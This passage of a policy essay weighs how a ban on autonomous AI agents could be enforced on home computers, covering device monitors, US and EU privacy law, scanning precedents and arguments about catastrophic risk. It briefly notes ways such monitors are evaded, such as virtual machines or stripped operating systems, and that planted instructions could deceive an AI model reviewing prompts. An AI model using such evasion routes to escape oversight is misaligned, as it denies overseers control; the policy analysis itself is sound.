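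Agent Detector could not detect an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on the real one. Companies can forbid virtual machines on laptops whose users don't need them, but a national ban would affect the programmers, students and security researchers who use them.

Devices also cross borders. Large manufacturers might add a monitor to keep access to a big market, but customs officers would still have to check the laptops of tourists and returning residents, and parts ordered from abroad. People can build a gaming PC from separate parts, so the officers would need to know which parts the rules covered.

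A company can notice when a monitor is missing from one of its laptops because it has a list of them. Canale and Soulis suggest treating more than a day without a report as a warning sign. To do the same, a government would need a register of every computer in the country, and it would receive false warnings whenever somebody went on holiday or stopped using an old laptop. It would receive no warning about a device that had never been registered.

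### The security risk of a mandatory monitor

Software that inspects every other program needs extensive access to the computer, so a fault in it can do extensive damage. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs partly in the Windows kernel, crashed about 8.5 million computers. That update affected only CrowdStrike's customers, but a mandatory monitor would be on nearly every device, including those in hospitals and power companies. An attacker who gained control of the monitor's updates could run software on all of them.

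Even careful developers make mistakes in monitoring programs. An early version of Agent Detector read the digital signatures on programs without verifying them, so anyone could have made a program look as if it came from a known AI company. Canale and Soulis fixed this. The detector also has to read parts of other programs' memory that may contain secret access keys, although it doesn't store the keys. Canale and Soulis try to collect as little as possible, but a monitor for an autonomy ban would have to collect much more, including prompts.

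Using AI to review those prompts would create another weakness. AgentSight's second language model reads the same text as the agent it checks, so if an attacker plants instructions in that text that deceive the agent, they might also deceive the model reviewing it.

Keeping the records on the device would at least avoid a central store of everyone's conversations with AI. The monitor could send the government only a yes or a no. But investigators would then have to examine the device to find out why the monitor had raised an alarm, and the owner could prove that the alarm was false only if the monitor had kept a detailed record of what they had typed.

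## Legal limits on scanning and searching personal devices

To tell an agent from a tool, a monitor would have to read people's prompts and keep a record of them. Courts in the United States and the European Union don't appear to have ruled on a search for AI agents, but they have ruled on searches of homes, phones and communications. Those rulings leave police fairly free to search one suspect's computer with a judge's approval, but make a compulsory monitor on everybody's computer very hard to defend.

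### What American courts count as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police investigating a crime usually need a warrant to search, which a judge may issue only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The warrant must also be particular, which means it describes the place police may search and the things they may take. Police can use a technique on anyone if it doesn't count as a search, so many important cases are about what counts as one.

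In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that measuring the heat of a house from the street with a thermal imager was a search. A federal agent had suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home, which typically requires powerful lamps that give off heat. Agents scanned the house, saw that part of it was unusually warm, and used the result to get a warrant. Under the ruling, police conduct a search when they use technology "not in general public use" to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going in.

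This rule clearly covers the radio receivers that can pick up a gaming GPU's signals through a pane of glass. Even a receiver that revealed only that a language model was running would be covered, because the Court treated every detail of the inside of a home as private. But the protection could weaken if such receivers became common household devices.

The law is less clear on electricity readings. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city in Illinois was searching homes when its smart meters recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed this because the city collected the readings to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. A government that collected the same readings to find agents could not rely on that justification.

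The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riley v. California* (2014) deals with devices that police already hold. Officers arrested David Riley after finding concealed guns in his car during a traffic stop, then looked through his phone. The Court ruled unanimously that they needed a warrant to search it. According to Justia's summary of the case, the Court reasoned that a phone reveals far more about its owner than a brief physical search does, and that its data can't be used as a weapon against the arresting officer. Police can still search a phone without a warrant in an emergency.

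Under *Riley*, an officer who seizes a laptop while arresting someone for fraud generally needs a warrant to search it for model weights and agent logs. This is a small obstacle, because judges routinely issue warrants for computers. Encryption is a bigger obstacle, since American courts disagree about whether suspects can refuse to reveal a passcode. At the border, customs officers can carry out at least basic searches of devices without a warrant.

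*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerns records held by companies. Police investigating robberies around Detroit obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018). The records covered about four months, or roughly 100 points a day. Older cases had held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a company, but the Court declined to extend that rule to these records and required a warrant. ZwillGen's *Summary of Supreme Court's Decision in Carpenter v. United States* (2018) lists what made the location records different, including how much they covered, how phone companies collected them automatically, and what they revealed about a person's life.

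The extract in UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* shows that the majority left the older cases in place. One of those cases lets police get bank records without a warrant, so investigators could still follow the payments of an agent that runs an online shop. A log of every site a household connected to over several months looks more like Carpenter's location records, because it reveals a lot and the internet provider collects it automatically. Courts have not settled whether it gets the same protection.

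Courts are now more likely to treat monitoring of a personal device as a search. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, police had obtained only a few hours of location data from Google. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a search too. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A monitor in the kernel, which can log thousands of events in a single agent session, would be much more intrusive than the location records in either case.

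### A warrant for one computer and a monitor on all of them

Suppose a marketplace notices that a seller has answered customers day and night for a month, and the seller's bank records show payments every few minutes. If running an agent were a crime, police could show these records to a judge and ask to search the seller's laptop for model weights, a scaffold and logs. Nothing in these judgments would prevent this. The logs might also show whether anyone had approved the agent's actions, which outside observers can't determine.

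In *Chatrie*, police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia used a warrant to ask Google which phones had been nearby. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* contrasts this "geofence" warrant with a traditional one, for which police first identify a suspect. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements. An enforcer of an autonomy ban might similarly ask Hugging Face for everyone who had downloaded a certain model. That request would be harder to justify, since the police in Virginia at least knew that somebody had committed a robbery.

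A mandatory monitor would scan devices without a suspect or a known crime. In the earlier example, one device in 10,000 ran a banned agent, which is far too few to give probable cause for searching any particular device. Even among the owners the monitor flagged, only 9% would be guilty. Courts refuse to define probable cause as a percentage, but the Supreme Court has found it for each of three men in a car containing cocaine, which suggests that a one-in-three chance of guilt can be enough, though 9% might not be.

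The best legal argument for a universal monitor is that some searches need no suspicion. In 1990, the Supreme Court upheld checkpoints in Michigan where police briefly stopped every driver to look for signs of drunkenness. Drunk driving, like running an agent, is a forbidden use of a legal object. But in 2000, the Court struck down checkpoints in Indianapolis that searched for drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. It added that police could almost certainly set up a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

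A government might defend a monitor as protection against catastrophe. That defense would be more convincing if laptops could run systems capable of causing one, and if the monitor looked only for those systems. A permanent search of every home for agents that sort photos and answer email looks much more like ordinary crime control. The monitor would also watch people at home all day, whereas a checkpoint delays a driver on a public road for less than a minute.

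### The European Union's proportionality test

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home, communications and personal data. Under Article 52(1), governments may limit these rights only if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate. The limit must also genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) restates this test in explaining a law on message scanning.

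A device monitor could easily meet some of these conditions, since a parliament can authorize it by law and preventing harm from AI is a legitimate aim. Necessity is harder to show, because the people most likely to misuse an agent could avoid the monitor by using an old computer or compiling an operating system without it. The government would have to justify monitoring millions of people who obey the ban when the monitor would miss many of those who break it. Proportionality would be even harder to show for an agent that harms nobody.

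The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids governments from imposing on online intermediaries a general duty to monitor what their users send or store. A hosting site is an intermediary, but a company that only makes laptops is not, so this rule would not directly stop a law requiring monitoring tools on new computers. Judges reviewing such a law would have to rely mainly on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

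In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. If a monitor gave the state the same access to everyone's prompts, it might be unlawful whatever its benefits. Prompts to a model at home can be as private as messages, although they are not sent to another person. In 2020, the same court allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only under a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The analysis must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. A supporter of the ban could argue that advanced AI is such a threat, but time-limited analysis is poorly suited to enforcing a ban meant to last.

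In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a state law that let an intelligence agency secretly search personal computers over the internet. The court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems. Authorities may secretly break into a computer only if there are concrete signs of danger to something as important as a person's life, and normally only with a judge's approval. This standard allows a search of a dangerous suspect's laptop but gives very little support to monitoring every laptop in Germany.

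### Five years of argument over message scanning

The EU's closest attempt at universal scanning is a proposed law against child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for abuse material, including in messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. To search those messages, a service would have to scan them on users' devices before encrypting them.

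| Text | Who decides on scanning | Encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, May 2022 | Authorities can order it | Included |
| Parliament's position, November 2023 | A judge can order it for particular users or groups | Excluded |
| Position of the Council (the member states), November 2025 | Each company decides | No compulsory scanning |
| Temporary law, July 2026 | Each company decides | Excluded |

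*CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes how Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning while it chaired the Council in 2025. Several member states objected, and Denmark gave up in the autumn. The Council then settled on making voluntary scanning permanent. A temporary law had allowed voluntary scanning since 2021, but Parliament rejected an extension in March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, and the law expired in April. In July, Parliament and the Council agreed on a replacement that lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes encrypted messages.

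The permanent law is still under negotiation. A Council of the EU paper, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), recorded in June that negotiators had provisionally agreed not to make companies decrypt anything. By late November, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine countries wanted companies to be allowed to search unencrypted messages for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Markéta Gregorová, one of Parliament's negotiators, argues that a law permitting mass surveillance would not survive in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

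On-device scanning could still return in a voluntary form. Ireland, which now chairs the Council, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warns this could let companies check messages on users' devices before encrypting them. Ambassadors from the member states discussed the law on 2 December, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December. Reuter considers a deal far from certain.

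After more than four and a half years, the EU has not agreed to compulsory scanning of everyone's messages, even for images of child abuse. Few crimes give lawmakers a stronger reason to act. A government that wanted to scan everyone's computers for unsupervised software would probably find much less support.

### Apple's plan for photos

Apple came closer than any government in Europe or the United States to scanning personal devices for illegal images. In August 2021, it announced that American iPhones would check photos before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. For each photo, the phone would compute a perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. It would compare the code with a list from child-protection organisations and attach an encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only after an account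 had about 30 matching photos. An employee would then look at them and report the account if they were illegal.

The threshold was a good protection against random errors. Suppose a photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match and a person uploads 100,000 innocent photos. The expected number of false matches is 0.1, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about

0.1³⁰ / 30! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶³.

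Apple promised that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year, but that calculation didn't cover deliberate attacks. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and produced images that looked nothing alike but had the same hash. An attacker who learned the hashes on the list could in principle send someone harmless-looking pictures that set off the scan. Apple planned a second check on its servers to catch these.

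Privacy groups and security researchers objected that the same system could search for anything a government added to the list. Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to add material. It paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) lists that decision as background to the European debate. In 2023, an Apple executive explained the decision with an argument similar to the critics', warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

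Apple's plan was also narrower than a monitor for agents would be. It covered only photos on their way to Apple's servers, so anyone could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos. Apple was also acting voluntarily. American law requires companies to report abuse images they find but does not require them to look. If Congress made them look, courts could treat the scan as a government search, and the Fourth Amendment would apply. A monitor that companies offered voluntarily would avoid this problem, but people who wanted to run agents could decline it.

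### The dispute over client-side scanning

Two months after Apple's announcement, 14 computer scientists published the best-known technical case against such plans. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that client-side scanning can fail, be evaded and be abused. Scanning fails when an innocent file matches. People can evade it by altering an image until its code changes, and they can test their alterations because the scanner is on their own phone. The scanner also gives hackers another program to attack.

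Abelson and colleagues worry most about abuse. A company that scans its own servers sees only what people have uploaded, but a scanner on the device could reach everything there, including notes the owner never meant to share. The list of forbidden files consists of codes, so users can't check what it contains, and they couldn't tell if a government added political images. They conclude that on-device scanning is bulk surveillance, even if most of the data never leaves the phone.

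Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at two British intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, wrote in a 2022 paper that they saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be made safe in many situations. For example, to prevent a government from adding other material, the software could use only codes that child-protection groups in several countries had each approved. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of such codes, says that matching known images works well and protects privacy.

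Defenders of scanning also point to its results. The EPP Group, the largest group in the European Parliament, says that companies' voluntary searches have produced up to 99% of reports of abuse material, and that these reports started four out of five criminal investigations. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, quotes a coalition that wants compulsory detection of known images. The EPP Group's figures are a good reason to care about scanning, but they come from searches of unencrypted content, mostly on companies' servers, so they don't show how much on-device scanning would add or how many offenders would move to software without it.

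The defenders have the stronger argument about random errors, as the threshold calculation shows, but the critics have the stronger one about abuse, because a rule that several organisations must approve each code protects people only while the government keeps the rule in place. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter in December 2026 urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

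### Why agents are harder to justify than images

A scanner for known abuse images compares files against a list of images that people have checked and that almost nobody may lawfully possess. No such list exists for autonomy. A government could list the hashes of models that work well as agents, but owning those models and asking them questions would still be legal under an autonomy ban.

In 2005, the US Supreme Court allowed police to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the dog would reveal only drugs, which the driver had no right to possess. The Court distinguished *Kyllo*, an earlier case about a thermal imager, because the imager could also detect lawful activity. A defender of image scanning could argue that a perfect hash match is like the dog because it reveals only illegal images. However, the Court later ruled that bringing a drug-sniffing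 dog to someone's front door is a search. A monitor for AI agents is like the thermal imager, since nearly everything it detects would be legal.

The EU's temporary law limits scanning even when the target is child abuse. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse and must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it. A monitor for AI agents would have to work out what a conversation is about, and a human reviewer would then need to read the user's prompts to check the monitor's findings.

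Apple's threshold of 30 matches wouldn't help much either. Thirty false matches in one photo library are very unlikely because each photo is a separate test. But monitoring software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same computer, so a nightly backup script could set off 30 alarms about an innocent person in a month.

Abuse images and AI agents also differ in the harm they cause. Each abuse image records a crime against a child, and passing it on harms the victim again. An agent that renames holiday photos harms nobody, so a court would see little benefit to weigh against the intrusion of a search. A legislature could make scanning easier to justify by banning possession of a few especially dangerous models and scanning only for those. That would be much closer to matching abuse images, but it would not detect agents built on other models.

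### States that require software on personal devices

Some governments have imposed monitoring software without these limits. In 2017, authorities in Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, ordered residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi on their phones and threatened to detain those who did not. The Open Technology Fund, a US-funded internet freedom organisation, had the app examined in 2018. The app recorded details that identified the phone, compared the hashes of stored files with a list of forbidden hashes, and prompted the owner to delete any matching files. It sent the results without encryption, so others on the network could read them.

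Police in Xinjiang could enforce the order by stopping people in the street and checking their phones for the app. Owners then can't quietly delete the monitor as they could elsewhere, but these checks require a large police presence and a population that cannot go to court. Even in China, the government has not always succeeded in imposing software on personal devices. In 2009, it ordered computer makers to include a filtering program called Green Dam with every new PC. American researchers found that any website could use flaws in the program to take control of the computer, and the government withdrew the general requirement after protests from users and manufacturers.

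Democracies have tried milder versions. In 2015, South Korea began requiring phone companies to ensure that customers under 19 had software that blocked harmful content. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found 26 security flaws in Smart Sheriff, one of the most popular of these apps, some of which exposed children's personal data. The rule covered only minors, and a parent could see what the app did.

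A state with the powers China has used in Xinjiang could order every computer owner to install software that monitors for AI agents, and punish those who refused. But Jingwang Weishi only checked for files on a list, which is much easier than telling whether anyone is supervising a model.

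## How much a ban with this gap could still achieve

A government that decided against monitoring personal devices would have to accept that some people would keep running agents at home. How much this matters depends on what the ban is for. If a single agent could cause a catastrophe, a ban that stopped 95% of agents might be nearly worthless. The same ban would succeed if the aim was to keep agents out of most offices and online markets.

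### If a single agent is enough

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that such a gap could be fatal. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, no government could remove the ingredients, and somebody would eventually destroy a city.

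Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably solve global coordination problems or stop individuals from breaking the law. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide.

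Threats of punishment don't deter these people, and Bostrom suggests that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. If the possible numbers span *k* powers of ten, dividing the number of attackers by *f* cuts the risk by a fraction log₁₀(*f*)/*k*, which reproduces his figures.

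```
                          k = 3     k = 6
halve the attackers        10%        5%
stop 90% of attackers      33%       17%
```

The formula assumes there are now enough attackers for a catastrophe anywhere in that range. If so, even a ban that kept agents from nine in ten would-be attackers would leave at least two thirds of the risk.

Bostrom concludes that general protection against such technologies would require extremely effective preventive policing. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would follow up on what it flagged. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The tags would also solve the problem of local agents, because they would record what people type and what is on their screens. Investigators wouldn't need to break encryption, and they could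 see whether anyone was at the keyboard approving the agent's actions.

Bostrom offers this as one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against others, and considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He warns that even a system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests starting with partial measures such as closer tracking of laboratory materials. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he doubts that governments can safely wait until a danger is obvious, because a surveillance system would take years to build and they might have only hours or days of warning.

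Bostrom's argument gives limited support to surveillance for an autonomy ban. It concerns acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, rather than acts like letting an agent sort photos. Bostrom also says that preventive policing depends partly on whether police can distinguish dangerous behaviour from behaviour they don't want to prohibit. This is very hard to do with agents.

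Bostrom's argument needs only a few people who want to cause a global catastrophe, so it is a weak objection that not many do, as *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues. A stronger objection is that an AI agent alone may not be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that a biological attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can guard these steps without knowing what software the attacker used. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can detect people asking models on local hardware for help with weapons of mass destruction, but this removes only one of the chances to catch an attacker.

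The gap is therefore most dangerous where an agent can do harm using only a computer, such as by launching a cyberattack on a power grid. The small models that laptops can run now are unlikely to manage this, but home computers may run much better ones in a few years.

### Whether dangerous work needs a data centre

The gap would matter less if dangerous work took more computing power than people have at home. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), examines what happens if AI improves mainly through inference scaling, or letting a model do more computation on each task. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training computation, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

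If progress came mostly from using more inference per task, having a model's weights would be less valuable. If the best performance took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could do only a hundredth as many tasks, and someone who had downloaded the weights for free would still have to pay for the chips. A home user would have the same model as a large company but couldn't afford to run it for as long on each problem.

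Ord notes that this reassurance fails for someone who needs only a few difficult tasks done. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10²⁷. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on about six trillion tokens would have used 10²⁴ FLOP, and it fits on a gaming GPU. If it normally writes 10,000 tokens to complete a task, the extra inference would take about a month:

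```
10,000 tokens × 10,000            = 100 million tokens
100 million / 40 per second       = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days
```

The GPU could finish sooner by working on many attempts at once, because it could use the weights for all of them each time it read them. A month is far too long to take to answer customers, but perhaps not to plan one serious crime.

The extra computation might also achieve nothing, since a small model can stop improving long before then. Ord expects inference scaling to help most where a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. Someone breaking into software can often check on a computer whether the attack works, whereas a pathogen has to be tested in a laboratory. The argument that dangerous work needs a data centre is therefore probably weakest for hacking, which also needs the least besides a computer.

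Even heavy inference can be spread across many sites. Ord points out that inference is easier to distribute than training, which would make data-centre monitoring, customer checks and chip export controls less effective.

Data-centre inference can also improve the models people run at home. A company can let a model compute for a long time, train another model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat the process. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The trained network reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 without search. The best humans are rated in the low 3,000s. Ord is unsure whether the method will work as well for language models. If it does, the trained models will keep much of the benefit of a data centre's computation but need far less computing power to run.

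Home computers also have a lot of computing power in total. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, estimate that the United States has 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with chips suited to AI. They calculate that using these would add 30 to 40% to the country's inference capacity. Their sum is in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second:

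```
data centres:   14 million chips × 2,000 TOPS   = 28 billion TOPS
PCs and Macs:   70 million × 150 TOPS           = 10.5 billion TOPS
ratio:          10.5 / 28                       ≈ 38%
```

This is a rough estimate of theoretical speed, and memory usually limits a home computer before speed does. Dunnmon and colleagues, who want the country to use this capacity, also report that models with up to 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of single questions. That result is weak evidence of how well such models work as agents over many steps.

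One person could also do less than the total suggests. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 133,000 average PCs, coordinated over the internet. But separate agents don't need to be coordinated. If 1% of the 70 million computers each ran one, there would be 700,000 agents. The need for data centres therefore limits very large projects much more than it limits widespread small fraud.

### Stopping before home computers become dangerous

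MIRI's plan is another way to tolerate the gap. If it worked, the models that fit on home computers might never become dangerous enough to need policing. Scher and colleagues want to act early, partly because monitoring will get harder as AI chips spread. Under the plan, inspectors would check that any permitted medium-sized training run used only approved methods.

The plan depends on almost every country taking part. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They admit that governments could abuse some of the controls, but they consider the alternative worse because the first group to control a superintelligence might have only one to ten people.

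The big advantage of this approach over an autonomy ban is that nobody has to find a home agent to limit what it can do. But existing models would stay in use, and home agents could improve even if nobody ever trained a better model. Computers would go on improving, and between five and six doublings of memory would take a gaming GPU from 32 GB to the 1,500 GB that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Hobbyists could also keep writing better scaffolds.

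Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could also fail if a different approach to AI needed far less computing power, and they see inference scaling as an early sign that large training runs may matter less. In late 2025, they thought their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. The release of GLM-5.3, which has hacking abilities, suggests that the plan may already be somewhat late for cyberattacks. It may still be in time to prevent the loss of control to superintelligent AI that Scher and colleagues worry about most.

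### Using the delay to strengthen defences

Other researchers would accept that dangerous abilities will spread, and would prepare for that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It recommends reducing the harm that a given ability does once people have it.

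The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government can monitor the leading developers by watching a few large companies. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little.

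Toner would instead treat the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water companies improve their security. Toner also supports better forecasting, so that preparations can start sooner, and limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

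The main doubt is whether the buffer is long enough. Toner writes that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. More recent benchmark scores suggest a buffer of about ten months for models that fit on one GPU, and less for attackers who can rent servers. Ten months is enough to fix many software flaws but not to build vaccine factories. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities and preparing before a model demonstrates them. According to Toner, the buffer for AI that can help novices create known pathogens had already begun when the essay appeared.

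Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic, partly because of how the software industry handled earlier hacking tools. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find security flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. They concede that the early years of the internet were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. They say governments have made slow progress because many agencies and lawmakers would have to cooperate, whereas an executive order can quickly restrict a few AI companies.

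Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attackers so strongly that defence may be infeasible. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time. This is a serious objection to relying on defence alone, but an autonomy ban that can't reach home computers has the same weakness. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast, and does not offer it as an answer to AI systems taking control. Defences are therefore a much better substitute for a ban meant to prevent misuse than for one meant to prevent loss of control.

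A ban could make defence harder. A hospital that obeyed it could not leave an agent testing its network overnight, but a criminal could still use a local agent to attack that network. Lawmakers could license defenders to use agents, but small organisations with the weakest security would probably find it hardest to get a licence.

### Companies, ordinary users and criminals

A ban without device monitoring would still strongly affect companies. A business that sells agents has an address, staff and a bank account, so regulators can fine or close it. Coding assistants and AI browsers would have to ask for approval before acting, and cloud providers could refuse customers who run thousands of agents. Since most people use ready-made products, the number of agents would probably fall sharply.

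The ban might also slow the improvement of local agents. Developers train open-weight models for agentic work partly because businesses want it, and would have less reason to if no business could legally use the result. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this would work well only if China adopted a similar ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention, discussed in *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, probably reduced the influence of biological weapons on world affairs even though the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Scientists still could not admit to working on these weapons, and Syria was the only country that had recently claimed to have any. An autonomy ban could similarly stop companies from advertising agents and hiring people to build them. It would have less effect on someone at home, who can download a model and doesn't need colleagues.

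The people most likely to obey would also be the least dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people run agents and 1,000 of them do so to commit crimes. If the ban persuades 95% of the ordinary users to stop, but only 20% of the criminals, the result is:

```
                     before          after
ordinary users       9,999,000       about 500,000
criminals            1,000           800
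criminals' share     0.01%           0.16%
```

The total number of agents falls by 95%, and the number of criminal ones by a fifth. Police would find it slightly easier to pick out the criminals, but more than 600 of every 601 remaining users would still be harmless apart from breaking the ban. The real effect on crime might be larger, because many offenders are unskilled and rely on commercial products. Either way, most of the burden would fall on people who meant no harm, which Kapoor and Narayanan think is one reason governments should hesitate to impose such restrictions.

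### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is an example of a government forbidding a particular use of computers. Until then, China had more miners than any other country. The government cited financial stability and energy conservation, and according to Morris (2022), it called mining an "extremely harmful" industry that threatened its goal of carbon neutrality.

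The table shows China's reported share of the hashrate, the computing power of all the world's Bitcoin miners.

| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| April 2021, before the ban | About 46% |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The figures for July 2021 to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and the April figure from the centre's earlier data. The October 2025 figure, from the tracking service Hashrate Index, appeared in a Reuters report republished by GulfBase (2025). Another company, CryptoQuant, put the share at 15 to 20%, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

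The fall to zero probably never happened. The Cambridge researchers estimate location from the internet addresses of miners who join mining pools, which are groups that share their earnings. They doubt that so many miners could have found new hidden sites within a month. More probably, many kept working through the summer and used foreign connections to disguise their location, then became confident enough to stop. Some avoided detection by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid.

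China's share of world mining therefore fell by more than half, but partly because mining grew elsewhere. Bitcoin News gives China's hashrate in late 2025 as 145 exahashes (10¹⁸ calculations) per second, and the Cambridge figures imply that the whole world had about 149 in January 2021. This shows that a large illegal industry was operating in China four years after the ban. Newer machines are much faster, so China could have reached this hashrate with fewer machines than the world had in 2021.

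The ban did not reduce mining worldwide for long either. The global hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second in late June 2021 but reached 194 in December and a record 248 the following February. Many miners moved abroad, and the United States and Kazakhstan gained large shares of the mining. A study cited by the Cambridge researchers found that the ban had worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. If one country banned autonomous AI, companies could similarly move their agents to servers elsewhere and keep serving customers over the internet.

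In most respects, a mining ban is easier to enforce than an autonomy ban. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that consume a lot of electricity around the clock, and they have to connect to a network to get paid. A local agent can run on an ordinary laptop with no connection. China's government also has more power over its citizens than a democracy does. An autonomy ban might therefore miss a larger share of the people determined to break it.

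However, people are more determined to keep mining because every additional machine earns money. The lawyer Liu Honglin, quoted by LexisNexis (2025), said it is hard to wipe out a profitable business. Many people who use agents only save a little time, and they might stop if doing so avoided the risk of prosecution. The recovery of mining in China may also partly reflect a choice not to enforce the ban strictly in later years, as Liu expects the policy to loosen gradually.

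The two bans also differ in how much evasion they can tolerate. Cutting mining by half is useful if a government wants to save electricity, but a ban that only halved the use of a technology would be a failure if one person could cause a catastrophe with it. A government would also struggle to measure how well its autonomy ban was working. Researchers can estimate illegal mining because miners connect to pools that keep records, but people who run agents offline don't report to anyone.
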